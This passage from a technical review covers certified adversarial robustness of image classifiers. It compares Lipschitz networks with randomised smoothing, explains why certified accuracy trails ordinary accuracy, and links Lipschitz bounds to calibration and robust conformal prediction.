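| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than smoothing, but smoothing is more accurate with enough runs, by 7.5 points at the larger radius. Massena and colleagues tested smoothing on only 100 images because it is so slow. Going from 60 to 120 runs added just three seconds, though, which suggests that most of the minute smoothing takes is spent on statistical tests for the million pixels. Faster tests could narrow the speed gap considerably.

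Smoothing may be more accurate partly because it uses an unconstrained network. When Massena and colleagues applied it to a Lipschitz network on photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs of the network per image to beat the Lipschitz certificate.

They also certified a network that marks bowel polyps in endoscopy images. At radius 0.1, the guarantee allows the network to miss up to 61% of the polyp pixels on average, and at 0.3 up to 87%. The network takes about 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough to use during an examination, but a surgeon would need a much stronger guarantee.

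### Randomised smoothing at the same radius

Randomised smoothing turns a majority vote over noisy copies of an input into a certified radius. If σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the two leading classes win shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain why this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise blurs any classifier, however jagged, and after the conversion by Φ⁻¹ each class's share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

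The true shares are unknown, so the program estimates them from a sample and allows for sampling error. Suppose every noisy copy gets the same answer, σ = 0.5, and the accepted risk of error is 0.1%. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 then roughly doubles the largest radius the program can justify, from 0.75 to about 1.6.

Smoothing takes seconds or minutes per image, but it certifies many more ImageNet photographs at radius 1 than Lipschitz networks do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 37% in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues reached 54% in 2022 by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Both groups tested samples of the images. LipNeXt reached only 22.4% in 2026, although this was a large improvement on earlier Lipschitz networks. Lipschitz networks are still the better choice for uses that need an answer at once or can't accept any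 chance of a false certificate.

### Training through interval bounds

Another group of methods trains a network on bounds computed for each input. Interval bound propagation, for example, gives every pixel a range, carries the ranges through the network, and trains the network to be right even in the worst case those ranges allow. Wong and Kolter's 2018 method uses tighter bounds that take more computation. Networks trained in these ways need no orthogonal layers, because the training favours weights that make the bounds tight.

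These methods are mostly used for the largest-single-change distance, since independent ranges for each pixel describe exactly that kind of attack. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with Euclidean ones. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives a Euclidean distance of up to 111/255. A Euclidean certificate of 108/255 therefore covers changes of only about 1.9/255 in every value at once. Conversely, a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per value guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, because an attacker could concentrate a larger Euclidean change in a single value.

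## Why certified accuracy trails ordinary accuracy

Even for the largest LipNeXt models, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is 11 percentage points below ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 16 points below it on ImageNet. People have no trouble recognising a photograph after a change that small. Researchers have variously attributed the gap to the task itself, the functions that a 1-Lipschitz network can represent, the number of parameters, and the amount of training data.

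### How far apart the classes are

Suppose a classifier correctly labels one photograph as a cat and another as a dog, each with a certified radius of r. If the photographs were 2r apart or less, the image halfway between them would lie within r of both, and the classifier would have to label it both cat and dog. Two images with different labels can therefore both be certified at radius r only if they are more than 2r apart. If many were closer, no training method could reach high certified accuracy at that radius.

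Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image collections by the largest change to any single pixel value. The collections include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Separation needed | Smallest separation, training images | Smallest separation, test to training |
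|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass if we exclude three images from SVHN and eight from Restricted ImageNet, some of which are duplicates with conflicting labels. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. This allows a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the usual 36/255.

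Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Their classifier gives an input the class of its nearest example. Suppose every cat image is at least 2r from every dog image. A cat image changed by less than r is still less than r from the nearest cat and more than r from every dog, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Ordinary networks can represent a similar classifier. When Yang's group trained one on the CIFAR-10 test images, attacks at a radius of 0.031 failed on 99.99% of those images.

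But the existence of a robust classifier is a weak requirement. Yang and colleagues also assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, and the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell only to 0.125, still twice the separation required for the usual radius. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image fell from 0.479 to 0.476. A robust classifier therefore exists even for random labels, which nobody could learn to predict on new images. Most of the separation comes from photographs being far apart regardless of what they show.

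The measurements weaken the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem where the two conflict, but its classes overlap, unlike the classes in these datasets.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

Huster and colleagues attributed the gap to the networks. They studied ReLU networks under the product bound, again with the largest single change as the distance, and proved a limit on how much the output can bend along a straight line through the input space. The sizes of all the changes in slope along the line, plus the size of the slope at each end, add up to at most twice the product bound. For |x| the total is 4, because the slope changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at both ends. Any such network for |x| therefore has a product bound of at least 2, although the true constant is 1. A zigzag with ten turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has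 a total of 22, so its product bound is at least 11 and its certified radii are at most an eleventh of what the true constant would allow.

In their experiments on MNIST, strengthening the penalty on the Lipschitz bound eventually stopped improving the certificates and lowered accuracy on both training and test images. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and that the field needed more expressive ones.

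Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, defend networks built from orthogonal matrices and GroupSort activations. Dividing an ordinary classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions, so a 1-Lipschitz function can represent any decision boundary that an ordinary network can. The signed distance to any boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is also 1-Lipschitz, however jagged the boundary is. To test this in practice, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them.

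These results are compatible because Huster's limit applies to stacks of ReLU layers certified with the product bound. It does not apply to networks with sorting activations or, according to a 2025 proof that Brau and colleagues cite, to ReLU networks with residual connections.

Even a network that represents the right boundary can have narrow margins. Their width depends on the loss, and Béthune and colleagues argue that a poor choice of loss has made 1-Lipschitz networks look weak.

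Their example is the usual cross-entropy loss with the score multiplied by a number τ. A two-class network scores two examples, one 0.2 on the correct side and the other 0.2 on the wrong side. With τ = 1, the loss pushes the misclassified example with a relative force of 0.55 and the correctly classified one with 0.45. The network's confidence in the correctly classified example is also only 55%. Training will then leave one example misclassified if doing so slightly widens the margins on a few others. With τ = 50, the forces are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so almost all of the push goes to misclassified examples.

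As τ approaches zero, training favours the classifier with the widest average margin, counting margins on wrong answers as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that this classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes do not overlap. With a well-chosen τ, they trained a small convolutional network that reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, repeated this kind of comparison with a single 1-Lipschitz architecture, varying one number in the loss. One setting gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy, while another gave 76.8% ordinary and 61.7% certified accuracy. So the architecture can generalise, and the loss determines which kind of accuracy generalises well. But no setting did well on both measures, so changing the loss alone did not close the gap.

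### The law of robustness

Fitting data smoothly may take many more parameters than fitting it at all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels closely. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, so that the input does not fully determine the label, and the model's error in fitting them must be below the noise level. The parameters must have limited size and affect the output at a limited rate. The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

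The proof is a counting argument. On such inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d. The chance that any one such function, fixed in advance, matches the noise in n labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them can match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

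For ImageNet, n is 1.28 million and d is 150,528. With p = 1 billion parameters, √(nd/p) is about 14. Reducing it to 1 would take about 193 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the largest LipNeXt has.

The constant of 14 applies to inputs of length 1. ImageNet pixel values vary by roughly 0.23 around their average, so a centred image has a length of about 0.23 × √150,528, or 89. In pixel units, the constant is about 14/89, or 0.16. If the labels are −1 and 1, a function with that slope could still certify a radius of about 6, again ignoring constants. The law at this size therefore does not clearly explain why networks should struggle at radius 1, let alone at 0.141.

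The assumptions are also open to objection. Natural images don't fill all 150,528 dimensions, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the effective dimension were 1,000, the bound for the same network would drop from 14 to about 1.1. A classifier can also be accurate on new images without fitting the mislabelled examples in its training data, and the theorem does not apply to such a classifier.

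In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the law's assumption about the inputs and proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p), which is only 0.04 for the ImageNet example. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) showed that having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. In their setting, a random-features model, in which only the last layer is trained, stays fragile no matter how large it is.

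Checking whether 1-Lipschitz networks can robustly fit the CIFAR-10 training images is a more direct test than the law. Prach and Lampert trained two such networks for 3,000 passes without the usual random cropping and flipping, using a loss that penalized narrow margins. The fully connected one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. The networks therefore had enough parameters to fit the 50,000 training images, though both did much worse on the test images. Huster and colleagues may have seen underfitting in 2018 because they trained for less time.

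### How much data robustness needs

Networks that can be certified on their training images but not on new ones have a generalisation problem, and adversarially trained networks have the same problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attack on about 93% of training images but 44% of test images. Better regularisation helped somewhat. For another method, TRADES, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the gap between training and test images from 43 points to 26 and raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

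Prach and Lampert show why robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification. In their constructed problem, all but one of an input's coordinates are 1 or −1 at random, and a fixed lookup table gives the label for each combination. The sign of the last coordinate also gives the label, but the coordinate's magnitude is tiny. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to label every input correctly. An attacker can set the coordinate to zero with a very small change to the input, so a robust classifier has to learn the table.

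With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The table then has 2²², or about 4.2 million, entries, and each extra coordinate doubles that number. The examples cover at most 1.2% of the entries. A learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists, namely the table itself.

This is a worst case, so Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which replaces each image's 3,072 pixel values with 3,072 new coordinates, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The coordinates after the first 512 hold only 2% of the variation, too little for a robust classifier to use, yet an ordinary network trained on those coordinates alone reached 85% test accuracy. The first 16 coordinates hold 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained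 on these reached only 43%. When they kept both groups and removed coordinates 17 to 512, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%.

Ordinary networks can use faint patterns that certified ones cannot, but the faintest patterns explain only part of the gap. With only the first 512 coordinates, an ordinary network still reached 91% accuracy, compared with 61% certified accuracy for a 1-Lipschitz network.

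The clearest evidence comes from Prach and Lampert, who trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and made more passes over the smaller subsets, so that every network got the same amount of computation. Adding computation without data helped less and less, but each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 62% to 95% would take nearly seven doublings, or about 5 million real images. This estimate is optimistic, because on MNIST the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100%.

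No set of 5 million labelled CIFAR-10 photographs exists, so researchers generate extra images with diffusion models. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl et al., 2024) added such images to the training of existing certified methods. This raised the best deterministic certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.95 points for changes of up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance, and by 1.39 points for changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. An earlier version of the study found that models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy tended to benefit more from the extra images, as one would expect if a shortage of data were limiting accuracy.

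Other groups have since gained more from generated images, up to eight points of certified accuracy in some cases, according to Brau and colleagues. BRONet gained nearly that much from them at the same model size, whereas quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters without generated images added only two points.

Generated images still help much less than real ones. Adding a million of them makes the CIFAR-10 training set 21 times larger. That is more than four doublings, which would add over 20 points at the rate for real photographs. Prach and Lampert found that the improvement eventually faded when they kept adding generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, and they suspect image quality is partly responsible. The extra images can also bring in information from outside CIFAR-10. For example, one group filtered its million images with a model trained on 940 million others.

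In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how far scale can improve adversarial training, which gives no certificates. They varied model size, dataset size and the quality of the generated images, and fitted formulas that predict accuracy under attack. Their best CIFAR-10 model, trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, reached 74% accuracy under attack. The formulas predict a plateau near 90%, and Brau and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

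In a small test, Bartoldson's group estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer showed what their labels said. This again raises the possibility that the task itself limits accuracy, but at a much larger radius. Their attacks could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, which is 12 times the usual 36/255. There is no comparable evidence of a human ceiling at 36/255.

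### Where parameters may still be scarce

For CIFAR-10 at small radii, the evidence favours a shortage of training data as the explanation for the gap. The classes are far enough apart to allow certification at these radii, 1-Lipschitz networks can certify nearly all their training images, and adding data has raised certified accuracy more reliably than new architectures or Prach's replacement activation. The loss still matters because it determines how a network trades ordinary accuracy for certified radius, given its data.

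ImageNet may be different. Hu and colleagues write that Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100 and degrade markedly on ImageNet, and LipNeXt was still improving with size at 2 billion parameters. Prach and Lampert claim only that their networks were large enough for the amount of data they had, and they expect larger datasets to need larger networks. Reporting certified accuracy on ImageNet's training images alongside test accuracy would help show whether these networks underfit it. If LipNeXt certifies few of its training images, it needs more capacity or better optimisation, but if it certifies most of them, more parameters alone are unlikely to help much.

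## Linking smoothness to calibrated confidence

A certified radius guarantees that changes to a scan smaller than the radius won't change a network's diagnosis. A doctor still doesn't know how likely the diagnosis is to be right, and has to rely on the network's stated confidence. That confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Some researchers hope that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant will improve its calibration as well as its robustness.

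### Measuring and correcting confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 70%, and 30 of them (75%) are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

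A signed version keeps the direction of each gap. Here it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points, which equals the average confidence (85%) minus the overall accuracy (81%). A positive value means over-confidence and a negative one under-confidence.

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence with a single number. Engineers divide every logit by a temperature T, choosing the T that minimizes cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. In a two-class network, a margin of 8 gives a confidence of 99.97%, and a temperature of 4 reduces the margin to 2 and the confidence to 88%. As with any rescaling of the logits, accuracy and certified radii stay the same.

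### How a small constant limits confidence

Suppose two inputs with opposite labels lie a distance of 2 apart, and neither label is in doubt. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, its vector of two logits can move by at most 2 between the inputs, so the difference between the logits can change by at most √2 × 2 = 2.83. To favour the correct class by the same margin M at both inputs, that difference must change by 2M, so M is at most 1.41. Softmax turns a margin of 1.41 into a confidence of 80%, which is 20 points too low if the network is always right about both inputs. With L = 4, the margin can reach 5.66 and the confidence 99.7%.

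Having more classes lowers the maximum confidence a network can reach under a Lipschitz bound. Few CIFAR-10 images are closer than 4.58 to an image of another class. If ten images, one per class, are each exactly that far from all the others, a 1-Lipschitz network can give every image a margin of at most 3.24 over the nine other classes, which limits confidence to 74%.

Temperature scaling can raise these confidences, but it also sharpens all the others. Suppose the two-class network with L = 1 also receives inputs from a distant region where one label is right 70% of the time. The correct margin there is 0.85, which the constraint allows. Multiplying all the logits by 4 raises the confidence for the original pair from 80% to 99.7%, but it also raises the 70% to 97%. A network trained with L = 4 could give the correct confidence for both the original pair and the distant inputs. A tight limit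 on the Lipschitz constant can therefore cause calibration errors that temperature scaling cannot fix.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't necessarily make a network over-confident, because it allows steep changes in the logits but doesn't require them. Perfect calibration is also possible with a small constant. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor that always gives the average frequency of a class is perfectly calibrated, even though its Lipschitz constant is 0.

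### LiST's search for a calibrated constant

In *LiST* (Lipschitz Scaling Training), released in July 2026, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues look for a Lipschitz constant that makes an image classifier neither under-confident nor over-confident. Dividing an L-Lipschitz network's logits by a temperature T makes it L/T-Lipschitz, so temperature scaling also rescales the constant. Since temperature scaling finds the best T for a network after training, they hypothesise that training with some constant, L*, produces a network whose best temperature is 1.

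Chiron and colleagues compared the two kinds of scaling on CIFAR-10. When they trained separate networks with different constants, calibration error was lowest at about L = 32. When they multiplied the logits of the trained 1-Lipschitz network by various factors, the best factor was only 1.85. In both cases, networks went from under-confident to over-confident as the scale increased, but the best values differ by a factor of about 17. They attribute this mainly to accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz network is right only 63% of the time, so it shouldn't be very confident, while the 32-Lipschitz network is right 87% of the time.

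Since the best constant depends on what the network learns under it, LiST adjusts the constant during training:

1. Set aside a tenth of the training images and start with L = 1.
2. Train for one pass through the other images.
3. Find the best temperature T on the images set aside, and replace L with L/T.
4. Repeat the last two steps until L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 passes.
5. Fix L, return the images to the training set and train for another 100 passes.

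For example, if L is 20 and the best temperature is 0.8, the network is under-confident and L rises to 25. If L is 40 and the best temperature is 1.25, the network is over-confident and L falls to 32. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so L rises quickly at first. L falls once the network has learned enough to become over-confident. On CIFAR-10 the process took about 2,200 passes, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of each other.

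Chiron and colleagues also prove that a calibrated constant exists, but they assume much of what the proof needs. They assume that training gives under-confident networks at some small constant and over-confident ones at some larger constant, and that the logits change continuously between the two. The best temperature must then equal 1 at some constant in that range. They acknowledge that gradient descent does not guarantee this continuity and that there might be more than one calibrated constant.

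The table shows their main CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. The attacks use a radius of 0.5, and the certificates use the smaller radius of 36/255. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 4.7 | +4.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Focal loss | 93.1 | 1.7 | +1.6 | 0.1 | – |
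| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 7.7 | +7.6 | 61.9 | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | −23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | −13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | +1.5 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 5.5 | +5.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | +0.1 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. In the last row, an offset added to the loss rewards wide margins. LiST settled at a constant of about 34.66 without the offset. It had the lowest calibration error in the comparison, and the offset let it trade accuracy for robustness while staying well calibrated.

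The 1-Lipschitz network's average confidence was about 40%, 23 points below its accuracy. This confidence is also well below the 74% ceiling in the ten-image example, so distance doesn't explain all of the network's under-confidence.

LiST reached an ECE of 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and 2.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, with constants of 24.96 and 14.72. Certified accuracy was much lower than on CIFAR-10, at 10.4% and 12.9%. Chiron and colleagues ran each of these experiments only once. Even the CIFAR-10 results may vary more than the three runs suggest. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 results for the same constant of 34.66, they report an ECE of 1.3% and a certified accuracy of 25.8%, almost nine points below the figure in the table.

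### Smoothness or the scale of the logits

Chiron and colleagues deliberately left temperature scaling out of all the competing networks in the table to see how well each training method calibrates a network by itself. But engineers can add it to any of these networks in a few minutes, so the results do not show that LiST beats ordinary training followed by temperature scaling.

For example, the L = 4 network's calibration error is almost entirely under-confidence, so a temperature below 1 could probably remove most of it. Its accuracy and certified accuracy would stay at 78.2% and 62.1%, close to the 76.9% and 63.1% of LiST with the offset. If so, someone who wants that balance could get it with a fixed constant and a temperature.

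There is also reason to doubt that smoothness itself produces LiST's calibration. Training an L-Lipschitz network with cross-entropy is the same as training a 1-Lipschitz network with its scores multiplied by L, so L has the same effect as Béthune and colleagues' τ. Chiron and colleagues make the same point and drop the multiplier from their loss. When LiST replaces L with L/T, it rescales each layer of the network, which is close to applying temperature scaling after every pass. Repeating this until the best temperature is 1 should leave the network with roughly the right average confidence, whether or not smoothness helps.

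Their experiments with smaller training sets fit this explanation. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, LiST settled at a constant of 34.66 and an accuracy of 87%, compared with 5.20 and 53% with 1,000 images. A simpler explanation for the drop in the constant than the one Chiron and colleagues give is that a less accurate network should be less confident, which requires smaller logits. They attribute the drop to a less complex task, but the network still has to tell apart the same ten classes.

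Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but it does not consistently push the network towards over-confidence or under-confidence. In Chiron's results, it increased over-confidence from 4.7 to 7.6 points. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) also found that calibration error on ImageNet was higher after adversarial training, at 9.0% compared with 3.7%. But their network appears to have been under-confident, because altering the images slightly to raise its confidence cut the error to 0.9%.

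Chiron and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ye and colleagues, who found that a Lipschitz penalty reduces over-confidence in transformers. The same doubt applies here, because smaller logits alone could cause that reduction.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks with many different Lipschitz constants, applying temperature scaling to each on the same held-out images, and comparing the remaining calibration errors at equal accuracy. The comparison should include an unconstrained network and several runs of each setting. If the differences disappear after scaling, LiST's gain comes from the logit scale. If networks with smaller constants still have lower errors, smoothness improves calibration in a way that a single temperature cannot.

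### Lipschitz functions as a test of calibration

Theorists also use Lipschitz functions to measure calibration error. These functions take the network's predicted probability as input, not the image, so they do not limit how sharply the network's output changes with the image. A network with a very large Lipschitz constant can therefore still have a low calibration error by this measure.

The test solves a problem with ECE, which Gopalan and Hu illustrate with two inputs, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. A predictor that gives both a 50% probability of label 1 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the labels are 1. If its predictions change to 49.9% for the first input and 50.1% for the second, ECE without bins compares each prediction separately with its label. It therefore jumps from 0 to 0.499, although each prediction has changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

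Binning doesn't solve the problem, because the error depends on the number of bins. With ten bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two predictions and the error is still 0.499. With eleven, both predictions fall in the middle bin, where the average prediction and the frequency of label 1 are both 50%, so the error is 0.

Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, avoids these jumps. For a predicted probability f(x) and a label y of 0 or 1, it is

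smCE = the maximum over w of the average of w(f(x)) · (y − f(x)),

where w can be any 1-Lipschitz function from predictions to numbers between −1 and 1. We can think of w as an auditor's betting strategy. For each prediction v, the auditor chooses a stake w(v), and wins that stake times the difference between the outcome and the prediction. No strategy makes money on average against perfectly calibrated predictions.

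If the auditor could use any strategy, the best average winnings would equal the exact ECE. In the example, staking −1 at 49.9% and +1 at 50.1% wins 0.499 on average. But under a 1-Lipschitz strategy, the two stakes can differ by no more than the predictions do, which is 0.002, and this limits the winnings to about 0.0005. Gopalan and Hu prove that changing the predictions by an average of d changes the smooth calibration error by at most 2d.

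### When ordinary training gives calibrated predictions

Smooth calibration error also helps to explain why some networks come out of training well calibrated without anyone correcting them. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, consider how much one could improve a finished predictor by adjusting its outputs. An allowed adjustment replaces each prediction v with v + η(v), where η is 1-Lipschitz and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in average squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. They prove that

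smCE² ≤ post-processing gap.

Suppose a forecaster always gives a 90% chance of rain and it rains on 70% of days. Lowering every forecast to 70% reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The smooth calibration error is 0.2, whose square is also 0.04. In general, if no allowed adjustment can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. Conversely, if predictions are nearly calibrated, adjusting them can reduce the squared error only slightly. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, with a slightly different measure of calibration.

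The predictor can be far from the best possible one, as long as no simple adjustment of its outputs helps much. A large network could represent such an adjustment by adding a few layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-trained network usually already includes these easy improvements. They call this inference a heuristic because the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds the improvements.

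Logistic regression, a simple model that fits an S-shaped curve to the data, shows how this can fail. In the paper's example, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The best S-shaped curve gives about 79% at 0.9, where the true probability is 50%. Adjusting the outputs would help, but logistic regression cannot represent the adjustment.

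The condition also has to hold for new data, not just the training set. Earlier image classifiers were often badly calibrated, and they fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Błasiok and colleagues argue that training loss and loss on new data are much closer for recent models trained on very large datasets.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant can prevent a network from meeting this condition. Chiron's 1-Lipschitz network would have a lower loss on held-out images if its logits were 1.85 times as large, but the constraint rules out that change during training. LiST removes this obstacle by letting L grow. When LiST stops, no change of temperature can noticeably lower the loss on the images it set aside. The theorem's condition is stricter because it covers every Lipschitz adjustment of the predictions, and a temperature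 change is only one kind.

None of this proves that a small Lipschitz constant gives good calibration. A simple bound is possible if the true class probability changes by at most K per unit of distance and the network's stated probability by at most L′. If the two agree at a training example, they differ by at most (K + L′)r at a distance r from it. At 4.58, the distance that separates most CIFAR-10 images from other classes, this bound is below 1 only if K + L′ is less than 0.22. A theorem linking smoothness to calibration would have to give a useful limit at the distances between real images, probably by using more of their structure than distance alone.

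### Protecting confidence from attack

Calibration on ordinary images doesn't guarantee calibration under attack. Emde and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier's confidence without changing any of its predicted classes. They lowered the probability of the true class, which makes the classifier less sure when it is right and tends to make it more sure when it is wrong. Changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. Accuracy stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

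Their defence, certified calibration, needs guarantees for each input that an attack of a given size cannot change the predicted class and can move the confidence only within a known range. They use these guarantees to calculate the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The worst attack gives each right answer the lowest confidence in its range and each wrong answer the highest. For example, if a right answer has a range of 80% to 95% and a wrong one has a range of 50% to 70%, the worst score is the average of 0.2² and 0.7², or 0.265.

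The worst ECE is harder to find because an attack can move predictions between bins. Emde and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer program and solve it approximately. An approximate solution can miss the true maximum, so this result is only an estimate, unlike the proven bound on the Brier score.

Randomised smoothing provides the two guarantees, but a Lipschitz network can supply both in a single run. With two classes, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an attack radius of 36/255, an attack can change the margin by at most 0.2. A prediction with a margin of 0.8 therefore keeps a margin between 0.6 and 1.0, which corresponds to a confidence between 65% and 73%.

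Combined with Gopalan and Hu's result, this limits how much an attack can worsen calibration across a whole dataset. With L = 1, an attack of that size can move each stated probability by at most 0.05, so it can raise the smooth calibration error by at most 0.1. At LiST's constant of 34.66, which calibrates the network on ordinary images, the same formula gives a limit above 1, so it guarantees nothing about calibration under attack. A local bound could be much tighter.

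### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a model's confidence with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It uses a score for how badly a label fits an input. For a target of 90%, one might score the true labels of 999 held-out examples and take the 900th lowest score as the threshold. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

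If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but it is an average over inputs, so coverage can be below 90% for some kinds of image.

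An attack can break the coverage guarantee by raising the true label's score above the threshold. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far the score can rise. If the network's constant is Lₙ and the scoring function's is Lₛ, an attack of size ε can change a score by at most Lₙ · Lₛ · ε. The method, lip-rcp, adds that amount to the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.90 and a possible change of 0.05, the set includes labels with scores up to 0.95. A true label that scored within the original threshold before the attack stays in the set, so the 90% coverage guarantee still holds.

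This protection adds labels to the sets. Massena and colleagues limit the number of extra labels by using 1-Lipschitz networks and a score that depends only on the label's own logit. The usual softmax score depends on all the logits, so its worst-case bound has to cover an attack that moves all of them in the most harmful directions at once. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, the robust sets contained 1.72 labels on average with the single-logit score and 2.38 with softmax.

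They compared lip-rcp with CAS, a method based on randomised smoothing, for a coverage target of 90%.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Labels per set | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.02 | CAS | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 s per image |
| ImageNet, 0.02 | lip-rcp | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s per image |
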